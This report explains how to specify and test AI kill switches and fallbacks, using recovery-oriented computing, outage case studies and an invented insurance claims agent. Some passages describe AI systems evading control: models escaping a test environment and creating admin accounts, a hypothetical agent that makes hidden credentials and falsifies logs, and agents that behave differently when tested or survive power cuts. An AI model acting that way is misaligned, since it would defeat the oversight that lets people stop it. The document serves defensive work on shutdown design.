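# Testing AI Shutdown and Fallback Mechanisms in Live Service

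## Recovery-oriented computing and the fallbacks of AI systems

Companies that deploy an AI system usually have fallbacks, which are mechanisms that stop or restrict the system, or replace it with something safer, when it fails or misbehaves. An operator can switch the system off, restrict what it may do, restore an earlier version, or pass its tasks to people. The fallback that stops a system altogether is its shutdown capability, which news reports and bills call a kill switch.

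Most of an AI system runs all day, and its defects show up in complaints, error logs and wrong results. A fallback sits idle until a real event requires it (a demand), so its defects can stay hidden until then. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to read claims and pay or refuse them. Claims arrive at 1,000 an hour, the agent can process 1,200, and the staff behind it can handle 100. If the agent starts to approve fraudulent claims, the insurer will want to cut it off within minutes. To do so, it must rely on a switch that perhaps nobody has touched since launch, and on staff who may not have decided a claim by hand for months. The insurer could try the switch on a test copy of the agent, but the copy lacks the real payment system, queue and staff. A test in live service, on the system that real users and tasks depend on, includes all three but also puts them at some risk.

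Engineers of internet services faced the same problem around 2000, and one research programme made testing recovery in live service part of its method.

### The Berkeley and Stanford programme

Recovery-oriented computing, or ROC, was a joint project of the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University. David Patterson and Armando Fox led it from 2001 to 2006, according to *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, the project page on Fox's website. Aaron Brown at Berkeley and George Candea at Stanford wrote several of its papers.

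Brown and Patterson (2001) argued in *Embracing Failure* that designers of dependable computers had relied on three assumptions: that engineers can build hardware and software that almost never fail, that they can predict how systems will fail, and that maintenance is free of error. None of these held for the internet services of the time. Google's search cluster had about 8,000 machines, and memory faults caused roughly 1% of them to fail each year, which meant more than one failure a week. Human error was also a major cause of failure, accounting for 52% of the outages in the public telephone network that did not come from overload.

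Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, a conference paper of 2002, described hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with", a phrase he adapted from the Israeli statesman Shimon Peres. If failures will come anyway, designers should put more of their effort into recovering quickly. The programme expressed this through a standard formula for availability, the fraction of time for which a system does its job:

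availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Availability depends on the mean time to failure (MTTF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR). *An Introduction to Dependability* (Patterson, 2002) works through a disk system with nine parts, whose failure rates add up to 18 failures per million hours, or one every 55,555 hours. If a repair takes a day, availability is 55,555 / (55,555 + 24), or about 99.96%. When failures are rare, the share of time lost is close to MTTR divided by MTTF. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) points out that a tenfold cut in repair time therefore reduces lost time about as much as a tenfold rise in the time between failures. Repair time is also easier to check, because anyone can time a recovery, while hardly any customer could verify the 120-year mean time to failure that disk makers quoted in 2002.

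The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much downtime failed recovery adds. Suppose Patterson's disk repair takes 24 hours nine times in ten, but in the tenth case the spare part is useless and the repair takes ten days. The mean repair time rises from 24 to 45.6 hours, which nearly doubles downtime even though the disks fail no more often.

Patterson counted a service as interrupted whenever what it delivers differs from its specification, which matters for AI systems too. By this standard, a claims agent that answers promptly but pays the wrong people has been down since its first wrong payment, even if the insurer has not noticed. Each hour the insurer takes to notice puts another 1,000 decisions in doubt.

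### Directed and random tests

Large commercial systems in 2001 had backups and transaction logs but still went down. Brown and Patterson explained that recovery code is hard to test and so often goes untested. They proposed that operators test it periodically in production, during normal operation. Operators would also go through realistic fire drills there, so that they already know how the system fails and how to repair it when a real failure occurs.

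To allow recovery testing in live service, a system must be divided into parts, so that engineers can exercise recovery in one part without harming the others. It also needs built-in fault injection, which deliberately introduces faults to trigger recovery. Recovery must still work if something else goes wrong while it is under way, because in a large system a second fault, or a mistake by the person doing the repair, is fairly likely.

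The recovery-oriented computing programme calls for both directed and random tests of recovery mechanisms in production. In a directed test, operators choose a fallback and exercise it at a time they know. In a random test, chance determines the time and often the target, and if the test is also unannounced, responders learn of it only when it starts. Patterson and fourteen colleagues, including Fox, Brown and Candea, describe the programme in detail in a Berkeley technical report of March 2002, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC): Motivation, Definition, Techniques, and Case Studies*. The report is a better source for the exact wording of the testing rule than encyclopedia summaries.

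An earlier paper that Fox cited, *Experiences in Measuring the Reliability of a Cache-Based Storage System* (Lambright, 2000), compares targeted with untargeted faults and gives a reason for wanting both. Targeted faults stressed important algorithms in a very specific way, but they covered only a small portion of the code because designing such tests for every algorithm on the machine was unrealistic. Untargeted faults measured the reliability of the whole system. It is unclear whether the Berkeley group took its pairing from this work, but the reasoning also applies to the insurer. A directed test can establish that the switch on payments works and how many seconds it takes, but it is much less likely to reveal that the only person authorized to use the switch is on a plane on a Sunday night.

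The group also wanted buyers to be able to compare systems by how well they recover. Stanford University's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003), a student summary of the project, describes a plan to inject hardware, software and operator errors, measure how systems respond, and publish the results alongside the usual measures of speed. Fault injection in production, often on live traffic, is now common practice and is known as chaos engineering, as Alvaro and Tymon describe. They add that there are far too many possible combinations of faults to test them all, so any test programme covers only a sample.

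### Why recovery paths decay

Patterson's terms help explain what these tests look for. A fault is a defect, such as a programming mistake, that stays latent until something activates it, for instance when the system first runs the faulty code. If the fault then affects the service, a failure occurs, and the time between the fault and the failure is the fault's latency. Latency tends to be short in code that customers use every minute, but it can last years in a fallback. Candea and Fox (2003) gave the reasons in *Crash-Only Software*: exceptional situations are rare, hard to handle and hard to simulate during development, yet the code that handles them must run flawlessly.

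A fallback deteriorates because people keep changing the system around it, not through rare use alone. In the blog post *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, Pan gives an invented but realistic example. A team launches an AI summariser behind a launch flag, a configuration setting that controls what share of users gets the new feature. Over two weeks the team raises the share from 1% to 100%. At the end of the quarter, an automatic clean-up tool lists the flag as redundant and proposes deleting it. An engineer approves, which removes the only quick way to turn the summariser off. Six weeks later, the company that supplies the underlying model updates it, and the summariser begins to invent clauses in legal documents. At two in the morning, the engineer on call finds that stopping it requires a new software release.

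Nobody in the story did anything a colleague would have questioned, since deleting expired flags is good practice. The summariser worked as well after the deletion as before, so no user or dashboard could have revealed the loss of the off switch. Pan recommends keeping two settings from the start: a temporary one for the launch, and a permanent off switch that has its own name and owner and is exempt from clean-ups. He also explains that three months without trouble prove little about an AI feature, because the supplier can change the model while the customer's code stays the same.

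A switch can also survive and still be faulty. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, described one such case in its firewall, which has a kill switch for disabling rules that misbehave. Engineers had used the switch a number of times before. On 5 December 2025 they followed their standard procedure for it, but for the first time they applied it to an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's missing results and raised an error. Websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served returned error pages for about 25 minutes. The mistake had been in the code for many years. The earlier uses of the switch had all succeeded, but they could not have exposed the mistake because none involved an execute rule. A test's coverage is the share of a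 fallback's possible faults that it would reveal, and here the earlier uses had left out a whole category of rule. Cloudflare's later post, *Code Orange*, reports that the company had finished the work that would have avoided the outage, including safer configuration changes and revised emergency procedures.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes an Amazon outage around 2001 in which the code worked as intended. The retail website showed shipping times for each product, and because the database that held them could not keep up with the traffic, engineers put a cache (a store of recent answers) on every web server. If a cache failed, its server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and the database, which had never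 had the capacity for that load, locked up. The whole site went down, and so did Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database. Gabrielson notes that simulating a cache failure would not have exposed the problem, because it only arose when many machines failed together.

Li, Cai and Lou (2026), in *Pilot Execution*, collected 75 recovery failures from the issue trackers of eight widely used systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. Of these, 38% had occurred since 2019, so the problem has persisted in mature software. Automatic recovery accounted for 61% and manual recovery for 39%. In 92% of cases the failure spread from the thread where it began to other threads, processes or services, which helps to explain why tests of single components miss such failures. Li, Cai and Lou selected critical reports and searched them for words such as "recovery" and "failover",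 so their figures describe how recovery fails but not how often it works.

Many fallbacks depend on people, who also make mistakes. In *Coping with Human Error*, Brown reported an experiment in which five technically skilled volunteers replaced failed disks in three storage systems. They had training and printed step-by-step instructions, and were under no pressure. On one system, their errors destroyed data in 3 of 31 attempts. Error rates on the three systems, including harmless errors, ranged from 8% to 23%, and on two of them errors continued as the volunteers gained experience. Five people are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the result somewhat weakens the case for fire drills, because drills can make operators better at recovery without making them dependable.

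Latent faults also accumulate, because they stay in the system unless someone looks for them. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents in complex systems arise from unexpected combinations of small failures. Drawing on Perrow, Brown and Patterson argued that many of the worst outages happen when an event triggers several accumulated latent errors together. A demand on a fallback is such an event, because something has already gone wrong and several seldom-used parts now have to work at once.

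Amazon's engineers concluded that they should avoid fallbacks almost entirely. Gabrielson argues that a trustworthy fallback might as well be used all the time, and that it makes little sense to switch to a worse system at the worst moment. He prefers to spend the effort on the main system and, where a fallback is essential, to exercise it in production as often as possible. This argument is persuasive for a cache but less so for the insurer's power to stop its agent. That power exists to end harm, not to keep the service up, so the insurer will still want it even if a more reliable agent makes it necessary less often. The insurer also cannot keep the agent permanently switched off to make sure that the switch works, so it has to rely on testing.

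### The kinds of AI fallback

AI fallbacks take at least eight forms, and each can have its own hidden faults. The examples below are invented, and all but the last concern the insurer.

| Fallback | Example | A latent fault it might hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | The insurer ends the agent's processes and cancels its access keys. | A second set of keys, added after launch, still works. |
| Cutting off users | The insurer blocks a broker who has learned to talk the agent into overpaying. | The block covers the website but not the newer phone app. |
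| Throttling | The insurer caps the agent at 200 claims an hour so that reviewers can check more of them. | The cap applies per server, and the insurer has since added four servers. |
| Disabling a capability | The agent still assesses claims but can no longer send payments. | An update gave the agent a second payment route. |
| Return to an earlier model | Last year's model takes over. | The supplier has retired that model. |
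| Transfer to a weaker model | A smaller, more predictable model handles the simple claims. | Nobody has adapted its instructions to the new claim form. |
| Handover to people | Staff decide claims by hand. | Half of the trained staff have changed jobs. |
| A vehicle's safe stop | A driverless car leaves the traffic lane and parks. | The car's map of stopping places is out of date. |

Pan recommends deciding on an ordered list of such positions before launch, so that the engineer on call only has to choose one. Between a weaker model and a full stop, his list has two options, which are to have the feature decline to answer in more cases or to have it show prewritten text. He also says that a supplier's model is usually available for 12 to 18 months, so a plan to return to an earlier model works only for a limited time.

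Few of these fallbacks are complete on their own. If the insurer stops its agent, 1,000 claims an hour still arrive and the staff can take only 100, so the queue grows by 900 an hour and the staff are in the same position as Amazon's database. Moving work to a fallback can also move the cause of the failure with it. Li and colleagues describe an incident in which an HBase server crashed while reading a corrupted file. The system moved the server's work to another machine, which read the same file and also crashed, and the repeated crashes threatened the whole cluster. Similarly, if an insurer returns to last year's model because forged invoices have fooled the current one, the same forgeries may fool the older model too.

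The table includes the driverless car because stopping is itself dangerous for some systems. Cutting the car's power at motorway speed would shut it down completely, but not safely. Its fallback is therefore a manoeuvre, and some part of the vehicle's software has to keep working to carry it out.

### How far the comparison with servers goes

To stop an AI agent, an operator relies largely on ordinary infrastructure, such as access keys, network rules, configuration files, queues and duty rosters. These parts degrade in the same ways as server recovery paths, and the same tests can find the faults.

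A design rule from the ROC programme also applies to AI systems. Candea and Fox wanted every component to have a power-off switch that lies entirely outside it, runs none of its code and does not rely on its correct behaviour. Their examples were killing a program outright with an operating-system command and turning off the physical or virtual machine it runs on. Cancelling the claims agent's key at the payment system meets this standard, but sending the agent a message to stop making payments does not, because that relies on the agent, whose behaviour is in doubt.

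The comparison is weaker for restarts. Candea and colleagues favoured reboots partly because a restart clears transient failures by returning the system to its best-tested state. By the estimates they cited, 80% of the application failures and hardware faults behind business downtime are transient. But restarting an AI model loads the same model, so if the claims agent overpays because of how its maker trained it, it will overpay again. Recovery then means replacing the agent with an earlier version, another model or people, and each replacement adds parts that can fail.

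Faults in an AI system can also be harder to detect. Cloudflare's servers were returning error codes, which set off automatic alerts, and the company declared an incident within three minutes. An agent that pays fraudulent claims still produces well-formed decisions, so the insurer may not learn of the problem until an audit. If the decision to switch to the fallback comes a week late, a fast switch does little to limit the losses.

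The ROC researchers also had no reason to consider that the system they were stopping might respond, since a database server does not react to a planned shutdown. An AI agent may be able to read about the shutdown, call tools, change settings and start other programs. If it can reach the fallback's controls, the outcome depends partly on what it does. It may also recognise a test and behave differently from the way it would in a real emergency, in which case a pass would be weaker evidence than the same pass on a server. Both concerns apply mainly to the parts of a fallback that rely on the model's own behaviour. They matter much less for a payment system that rejects the agent's key, since it will do so whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

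## Stating what a fallback must do before testing it

If an insurer tells its board "we can shut the agent down", no test can refute the claim, because it is still true in some sense even if the shutdown takes two days or a forgotten copy of the agent keeps running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to have the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A tester would also need to know exactly what must stop, how soon, and what would count as proof.

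A testable version for the insurer might be that, at any hour of any day, no copy of the agent can send another fraudulent payment once 30 minutes have passed since the first. A single shutdown that takes longer, on a Sunday for example, would refute this.

The time limit should come from the harm the insurer can bear, whatever the speed of its present switch. Suppose that 5% of the agent's 1,000 decisions an hour are payments on fraudulent claims, at $2,000 each. The hourly loss is

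1,000 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $100,000

so an insurer that will tolerate a loss of $50,000 has half an hour. If the share of fraudulent claims were 10%, it would have a quarter of an hour. The limit therefore means little unless the insurer also states the worst failure it is planning for.

Four things have to happen in that half hour: someone or something detects the problem, a named person decides to act, the switch takes effect, and the insurer proves that every running copy has stopped. Afterwards a replacement has to take over the work, and eventually normal service has to return. Each of these six steps needs its own pass criterion and time limit, because a test that measures only the total time cannot show which step was slow. The stop as a whole is also less reliable than its individual steps. If each of the first four steps works 19 times in 20, and they fail independently, the whole stop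 works only about 81% of the time.

The insurer in this invented example allows 15 minutes for detection, 10 for the decision, 1 for the action and 4 for the proof.

### Detection and decision

The insurer's most obvious way to detect fraudulent payments is to have staff re-check a random sample of decisions. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample needs 59 claims to have a 95% chance of containing at least one bad one. Staff would have to check 236 claims an hour to get through 59 in 15 minutes, but they can handle only 100 an hour. Even if they dropped all other work, they would see a bad claim within 15 minutes only 72% of the time, assuming they recognise every bad claim. The insurer can work this out before it tests anything. It must either add an automatic check, such as an alarm on the total paid per hour, or accept slower detection and a larger loss.

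Automatic monitors need a criterion that allows for chance. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 on some runs but not others. A single trial of any of those 12 could have produced either result. The insurer might therefore require that an alert reach the manager on duty within 15 minutes in at least 19 of 20 trials with varied false claims.

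The specification should then name a person and a deputy for every hour of the week, and allow that person to stop the agent without anyone's approval. This step passes if, within ten minutes of the alert, the person either orders the stop or records why the alert is false.

Nobody may answer an alert, or the person who answers may hesitate. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted for such cases after its models escaped from a test environment. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule still depends on a responder who is awake, and OpenAI says it aims to have fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The insurer could partly automate its own shutdown with a timer that blocks payments if nobody answers within ten minutes. Each unanswered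 false alarm would then hold up 1,000 claims an hour, so the insurer would also need to set a limit on false alarms.

A default also helps when managers are reluctant to shut a system down. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports the view of Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, that companies have poor incentives to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. A manager who has to justify those costs during an incident will probably wait for more evidence. Acting is easier if the company has already agreed on a threshold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends that frontier developers set thresholds based on measurable capabilities, such as autonomous replication, that trigger a specific response. The insurer's threshold could be much simpler, for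 instance hourly payments at one and a half times their usual level.

### The levels at which a stop can act

There may be several ways to stop an AI system, and different organisations may control them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes levels of intervention that run from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical control to carry out a stop, who need not be the system's developers. A stop can be narrow or broad at any level. For example, a network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. Broader stops tend to disrupt more people unconnected with the incident.

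*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists similar actions in order of escalation, along with who would have to carry out each one and why it might fail. The table below combines the two accounts. Entries that neither account covers follow the same reasoning.

| Level | A stop at this level | Who controls it | What it can miss |
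|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Withdraw the model and lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Developer | Copies on hardware that the developer does not control |
| Serving software | End the programs that run the agent | The company that deploys it | Programs that another team, or the agent, has started elsewhere |
| Accounts | Cancel access keys or suspend a customer | Developer, cloud provider | Keys that nobody has listed |
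| Network | Block one address, or all connections | Data-centre operator, internet carriers | Any path that the blockers overlook |
| Chips | Switch off one chip, or a whole data centre | Data-centre operator | Copies in other data centres |
| Power | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Sites with their own backup power |

Colgan and colleagues give an invented case that shows how a shutdown at one level can miss copies of a model running at another. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware, so withdrawing the model from the developer's own servers would not stop the agent. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates new credentials under the firm's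 billing account. The firm can cancel every key on its list and still miss some, because no complete list exists. The agent also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The falsified logs also undermine the earlier 81% figure, which is based on the assumption that links fail independently. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. The system could thus make several links fail together. This is unlikely with an ordinary claims agent, but it is another reason to follow Candea and Fox's rule and keep the switch outside the system it stops.

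A stop can also halt more than it should. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, the only stop it could apply quickly. A specification should therefore list what must keep running as well as what must stop. Some products let the operator choose the scope. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that it blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to the company, the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A buyer could turn that claim into a criterion by specifying which credentials must be blocked, which kinds of evasion the stop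 must withstand and how many seconds it may take.

With most of these switches, someone must first find the copy. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall about an alternative: a data-centre chip that works only while it keeps receiving an authorised message, say every minute. If the messages stop, the chip stops working, even if nobody knows what it was running. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something similar in 2024, with an operating licence for each chip. The idea covers unlisted copies, but only on chips that have the mechanism. Axios notes that present versions would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries would have to coordinate to put them into all cutting-edge chips.

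The insurer owns few of these levels. It rents its model from a supplier, and the supplier or a cloud company controls the chips. The insurer does control the agent's software and keys and, most importantly, its own payment system. If its specification relies on any other level, it needs the owner's agreement, a phone number that someone answers at night, and a promised response time.

### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

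Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not count on cutting the power to stop a dangerous AI system. They consider a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that no developer can shut down. They leave aside a civilisational emergency, in which officials might disregard the law. In their scenario, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If private companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time.

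The paper identifies five failure modes for a shutdown order, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the agent is hard because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. The paper also notes that its analysis is limited, because an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order will probably survive a power cut.

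The evidence on backup power comes from accidents. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, has had at least three broadly similar events. Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power on the morning of 22 July 2026 after a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia. It was PJM's largest such transfer, and the report lists similar events on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025. NERC, the North American grid-reliability body, reviewed an earlier event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When investigators asked data-centre owners about the cause, they learned that the sites had transferred their loads to backup systems in response to the disturbance.

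An engineer who designs these systems describes the sequence in Power Magazine. A switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, batteries take over, the generators receive a signal to start, and the computers carry on without dropping a transaction. In these events, the data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid when nobody was trying to shut anything down, but the same backup systems would keep the computers running after an ordered disconnection. The test criterion has to refer to the computing, because a test that only checked whether the site was off the grid would pass while every model in the building kept running.

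A sudden disconnection can also affect the grid. PJM reports that when 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected in July 2026, the voltage rose and caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. A data centre's operator is better placed than a utility to stop the servers, because it can cut the supply between the backup equipment and the servers. A stop by the operator is therefore worth specifying and testing, and disconnection from the grid is a poor substitute for it.

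### Which switch reaches an unreleased model

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The incident raises the question of which of OpenAI's existing switches could have reached that model.

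The switches that protect customers could not stop the model, because it had no customer accounts to suspend and was not part of any product that OpenAI could withdraw. OpenAI acknowledges that the safety classifiers and automatic reviewers in its products did not cover the evaluation, and neither did the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Staff could stop the model through the serving software by ending the evaluation runs, which they began to do on 19 July after a security alert. OpenAI's technical report adds that they then blocked the evaluation from starting again, removed administrator accounts that the models had created, and cut the test environment's network access.

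Staff could have used that switch much earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Stopping it might not have prevented the break-in, which came from later runs. Still, a faster or more powerful switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the obstacle was the decision not to stop the run.

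OpenAI needed more time to confirm that everything had stopped than to stop it. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in a follow-up letter to the company that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another, so ending any one run would have left many others going. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work involving that family of models had shut down. On 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the research model. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic and had gone unnoticed for six days.

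A specification can guard against both problems. It should define a copy broadly enough to include other saved versions of the model and models derived from it. It should also require evidence beyond a list of known copies, because the list cannot reveal an unknown one. This second kind of evidence should come from a point that every copy must pass through to do harm. A developer might compare its list with the activity on all its machines, and look hardest at those with little activity. The insurer's task is easier because a copy of its agent can lose money only through the payment system.

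### The claims agent's specification

The insurer has three fallbacks. It can return to an earlier model, have the agent write drafts for people to approve, or stop the agent altogether. The limits for detection and decision are the same for all three, but the other links differ.

| | Earlier model | Drafts that people approve | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | The errors began with an update to the model | The agent makes too many errors, but its work is still useful | The agent acts outside its task, or nobody knows the cause |
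| Action: 1 minute after the decision | The payment system rejects the current agent's keys | The payment system rejects any payment that a member of staff has not approved | The payment system rejects the agent's keys, and its programs end |
| Proof: 4 minutes after the action | Trial payments with every old key fail, and no claims reach the current model | Trial payments without approval fail on every payment route | Trial payments fail, and the supplier's usage records show no requests from the agent |
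| Replacement | Within 15 minutes, the earlier model decides 1,000 claims an hour and matches staff on at least 97 of 100 past claims | Within 15 minutes, staff decide 100 claims an hour and reject at least 9 of 10 deliberately wrong drafts | Within 30 minutes, staff decide 100 claims an hour by hand, the most urgent first |
| Restoration | The queue is back to normal within 2 hours of the restart | The queue is back to normal within 5 hours of the restart, after one hour of drafts | The queue is back to normal within 5 hours of the restart, after a one-hour stop |

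All three start at the payment system, which is outside the agent and responds in seconds. Once that system blocks the agent's payments, a slow changeover delays claims but loses no more money. If the earlier model takes its full 15 minutes to start, 250 customers wait a little longer.

The drafts need a different kind of proof because the agent keeps running. The insurer has to show that no copy of the agent can pay anyone without a person's approval. This must hold for every payment route, including any that an update has added since the last check.

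The table makes the drafts look less attractive than they might in a planning meeting, because it assumes that staff need as long to check a draft as to decide a claim from scratch. On that assumption, staff get through no more claims with drafts than they would after a full stop, and 900 an hour join the queue either way. Staff could go faster by approving drafts with less care, which is why the criterion includes deliberately wrong ones. If a test showed that staff could check 200 drafts an hour and still reject nine bad ones in ten, the insurer would have good reason to prefer the drafts. Until then, only the earlier model can keep up with demand, and it may share the weakness that caused the trouble.

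The restoration limits follow from the agent's spare capacity of 200 claims an hour. At that rate, it needs four and a half hours to clear the backlog from each hour it is fully stopped. Managers will feel pressure to restart early as the queue grows, so the insurer should also set the conditions for a restart in advance. It could require a written statement of the cause, approval from a named manager, and a test in which the false claims that set off the alarm are resubmitted and the agent refuses them.

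## Directed tests in live service

The insurer now has a written limit for each step of each fallback, and it can check one fallback against those limits with a directed test in live service. Most of the work is in limiting the effects of a failed test, and nearly all of that work is done before the test begins.

### The procedure

In a directed test, the operator first states the expected result, measures normal service, chooses how much traffic to expose, and sets abort conditions. The operator then injects a fault or triggers the fallback, observes each part of the response, restores normal service, and records what happened.

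Suppose the insurer wants to test its full stop on 5% of claims for two hours. It might expect the payment system to reject the agent's keys for those claims within a minute of the order, staff to decide about 50 claims an hour by hand, and customers with claims in the other 95% to notice nothing. It should write down these expectations beforehand, because almost any outcome can look acceptable afterwards. For example, if staff need 40 minutes to find the manual claim form, someone may excuse the delay because it was a first attempt.

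To tell whether the test changed anything, the insurer needs figures for normal service at the same hour of the same weekday, such as claims decided, waiting times and money paid out. A control group that runs at the same time is better still. Netflix built its ChAP tool around this idea. In an example from *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017), a fictional engineer wants to know whether Netflix can cope with losing one of its internal services. ChAP sets up two new groups of servers and sends each 0.15% of requests for 30 minutes. Calls to the service all fail in one group and work normally in the other. A busy evening affects both groups equally, so it does not distort the comparison. According to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), ChAP also watches for harm to customers during the experiment, and a second program then checks whether the groups differ by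 more than chance would explain.

Netflix's 0.15% share of traffic is too small for the insurer, which handles 1,000 claims an hour and would test only one or two of them. Testing 5% of claims for two hours covers 100 claims, which is enough to find out whether the switch works and whether staff know what to do. It is too few to find rare faults reliably, since more than a third of such tests would miss a fault that affects one claim in a hundred. The upper limit is 10% of claims, because a queue starts to grow if staff receive more than that.

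An abort condition is a threshold, set in advance, at which the operator ends the test and restores normal service. The insurer might choose a staff queue of 50 claims, or a single rejected payment outside the test group, and it should assign one person to watch for both. The condition has to allow for the time an abort takes. For example, the insurer might later test a complete stop and accept a backlog of at most 1,800 claims. If restarting the agent takes ten minutes, another 150 claims will arrive in that time, so the insurer has to abort at 1,650. Google's engineers review every test beforehand and require a plan for reversing it, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*, an inside account of the company's disaster exercises.

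If the duty manager simply uses the switch, the test covers the action and everything after it, while injecting a fault and waiting for a response also tests detection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between AI agents, gives the usual reason for injecting faults, which is that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. One tool it lists, AgentChaos, alters the responses that agents receive from their language model. A simpler method would be for the insurer to submit false claims payable to its own bank account, so that it gets the money back if the agent pays them. A directed test is a poor check on the decision step, though, because a manager who knows when to expect an alert will answer it promptly.

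Somebody has to record when each step finishes during the test. The insurer might stay within its half hour overall because detection took 5 minutes instead of the permitted 15, even though proving that every copy had stopped took 14 minutes instead of the permitted 4. On a night with slower detection, the same proof would push the total over the limit. Logs can supply many of these times. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose recording each run of an agent system as a sequence of messages, tool calls and memory operations, then checking it against machine-checkable rules to find the first step that broke one. For the insurer, one rule could be that no payment request follows a stop order. The paper includes no experimental results, so it is not yet known how well the method works. Whatever the method, the payment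 records should come from the payment system and not from the agent's own logs.

Restoration is part of the test and can fail like any other step. In one exercise, Google's engineers turned off a data centre, and many of its machines did not restart. The engineers took a night and a day to discover that the site had run out of the temporary network addresses that machines request when they start.

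The record should include the expected and actual results, the version of the agent, the people on duty, and every fault found, with a person responsible for fixing it and a date for the retest. Without the version and the duty list, nobody can judge whether a pass still applies after an update or a change of staff.

### From discussion to full stop

The insurer can work up to a full stop through a series of cheaper and safer tests, each adding a real element that the previous one lacked.

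| Test | What the insurer does | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | The people on duty talk through a fraud that starts on a Sunday night. | Nobody has authority to stop the agent, or two teams each expect the other to act. | Whether any switch works |
| Test copy | Engineers stop a copy of the agent and inject faults into it. | Bugs in the switch and in the recovery code | Faults in the real keys, settings and payment routes, and how staff respond |
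| Small share of live traffic | Staff take over 5% of real claims for two hours. | Keys that still work after the stop, missing forms, staff who have forgotten the rules | What happens once claims arrive faster than staff can decide them |
| Full stop | The insurer turns the whole agent off for two hours. | The backlog, the strain on staff, and the time that restoration takes | What happens if the stop lasts longer, or if something else fails as well |

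The discussion exercise takes a few people an hour, so there is little reason to skip it, but participants can only describe what they believe would happen. The largest step is from the test copy to live traffic, and some engineers doubt that the copy is an adequate substitute. In *Fault Injection in Production*, Allspaw argued that engineers at the online marketplace Etsy had to see the production system tolerate failures, and his first reason was that test environments differ from production. *Weathering the Unexpected* recommends a sandbox for a test that nobody has tried before, but adds that the sandbox's settings may differ so much from production that the results are less realistic.

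### What test copies can find

Even so, engineers can find many faults on a copy. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, a reviewer could have seen the fault almost at a glance, because the error handler was empty, only logged the error, shut down the whole cluster in response to an overly general error, or contained a note such as "TODO".

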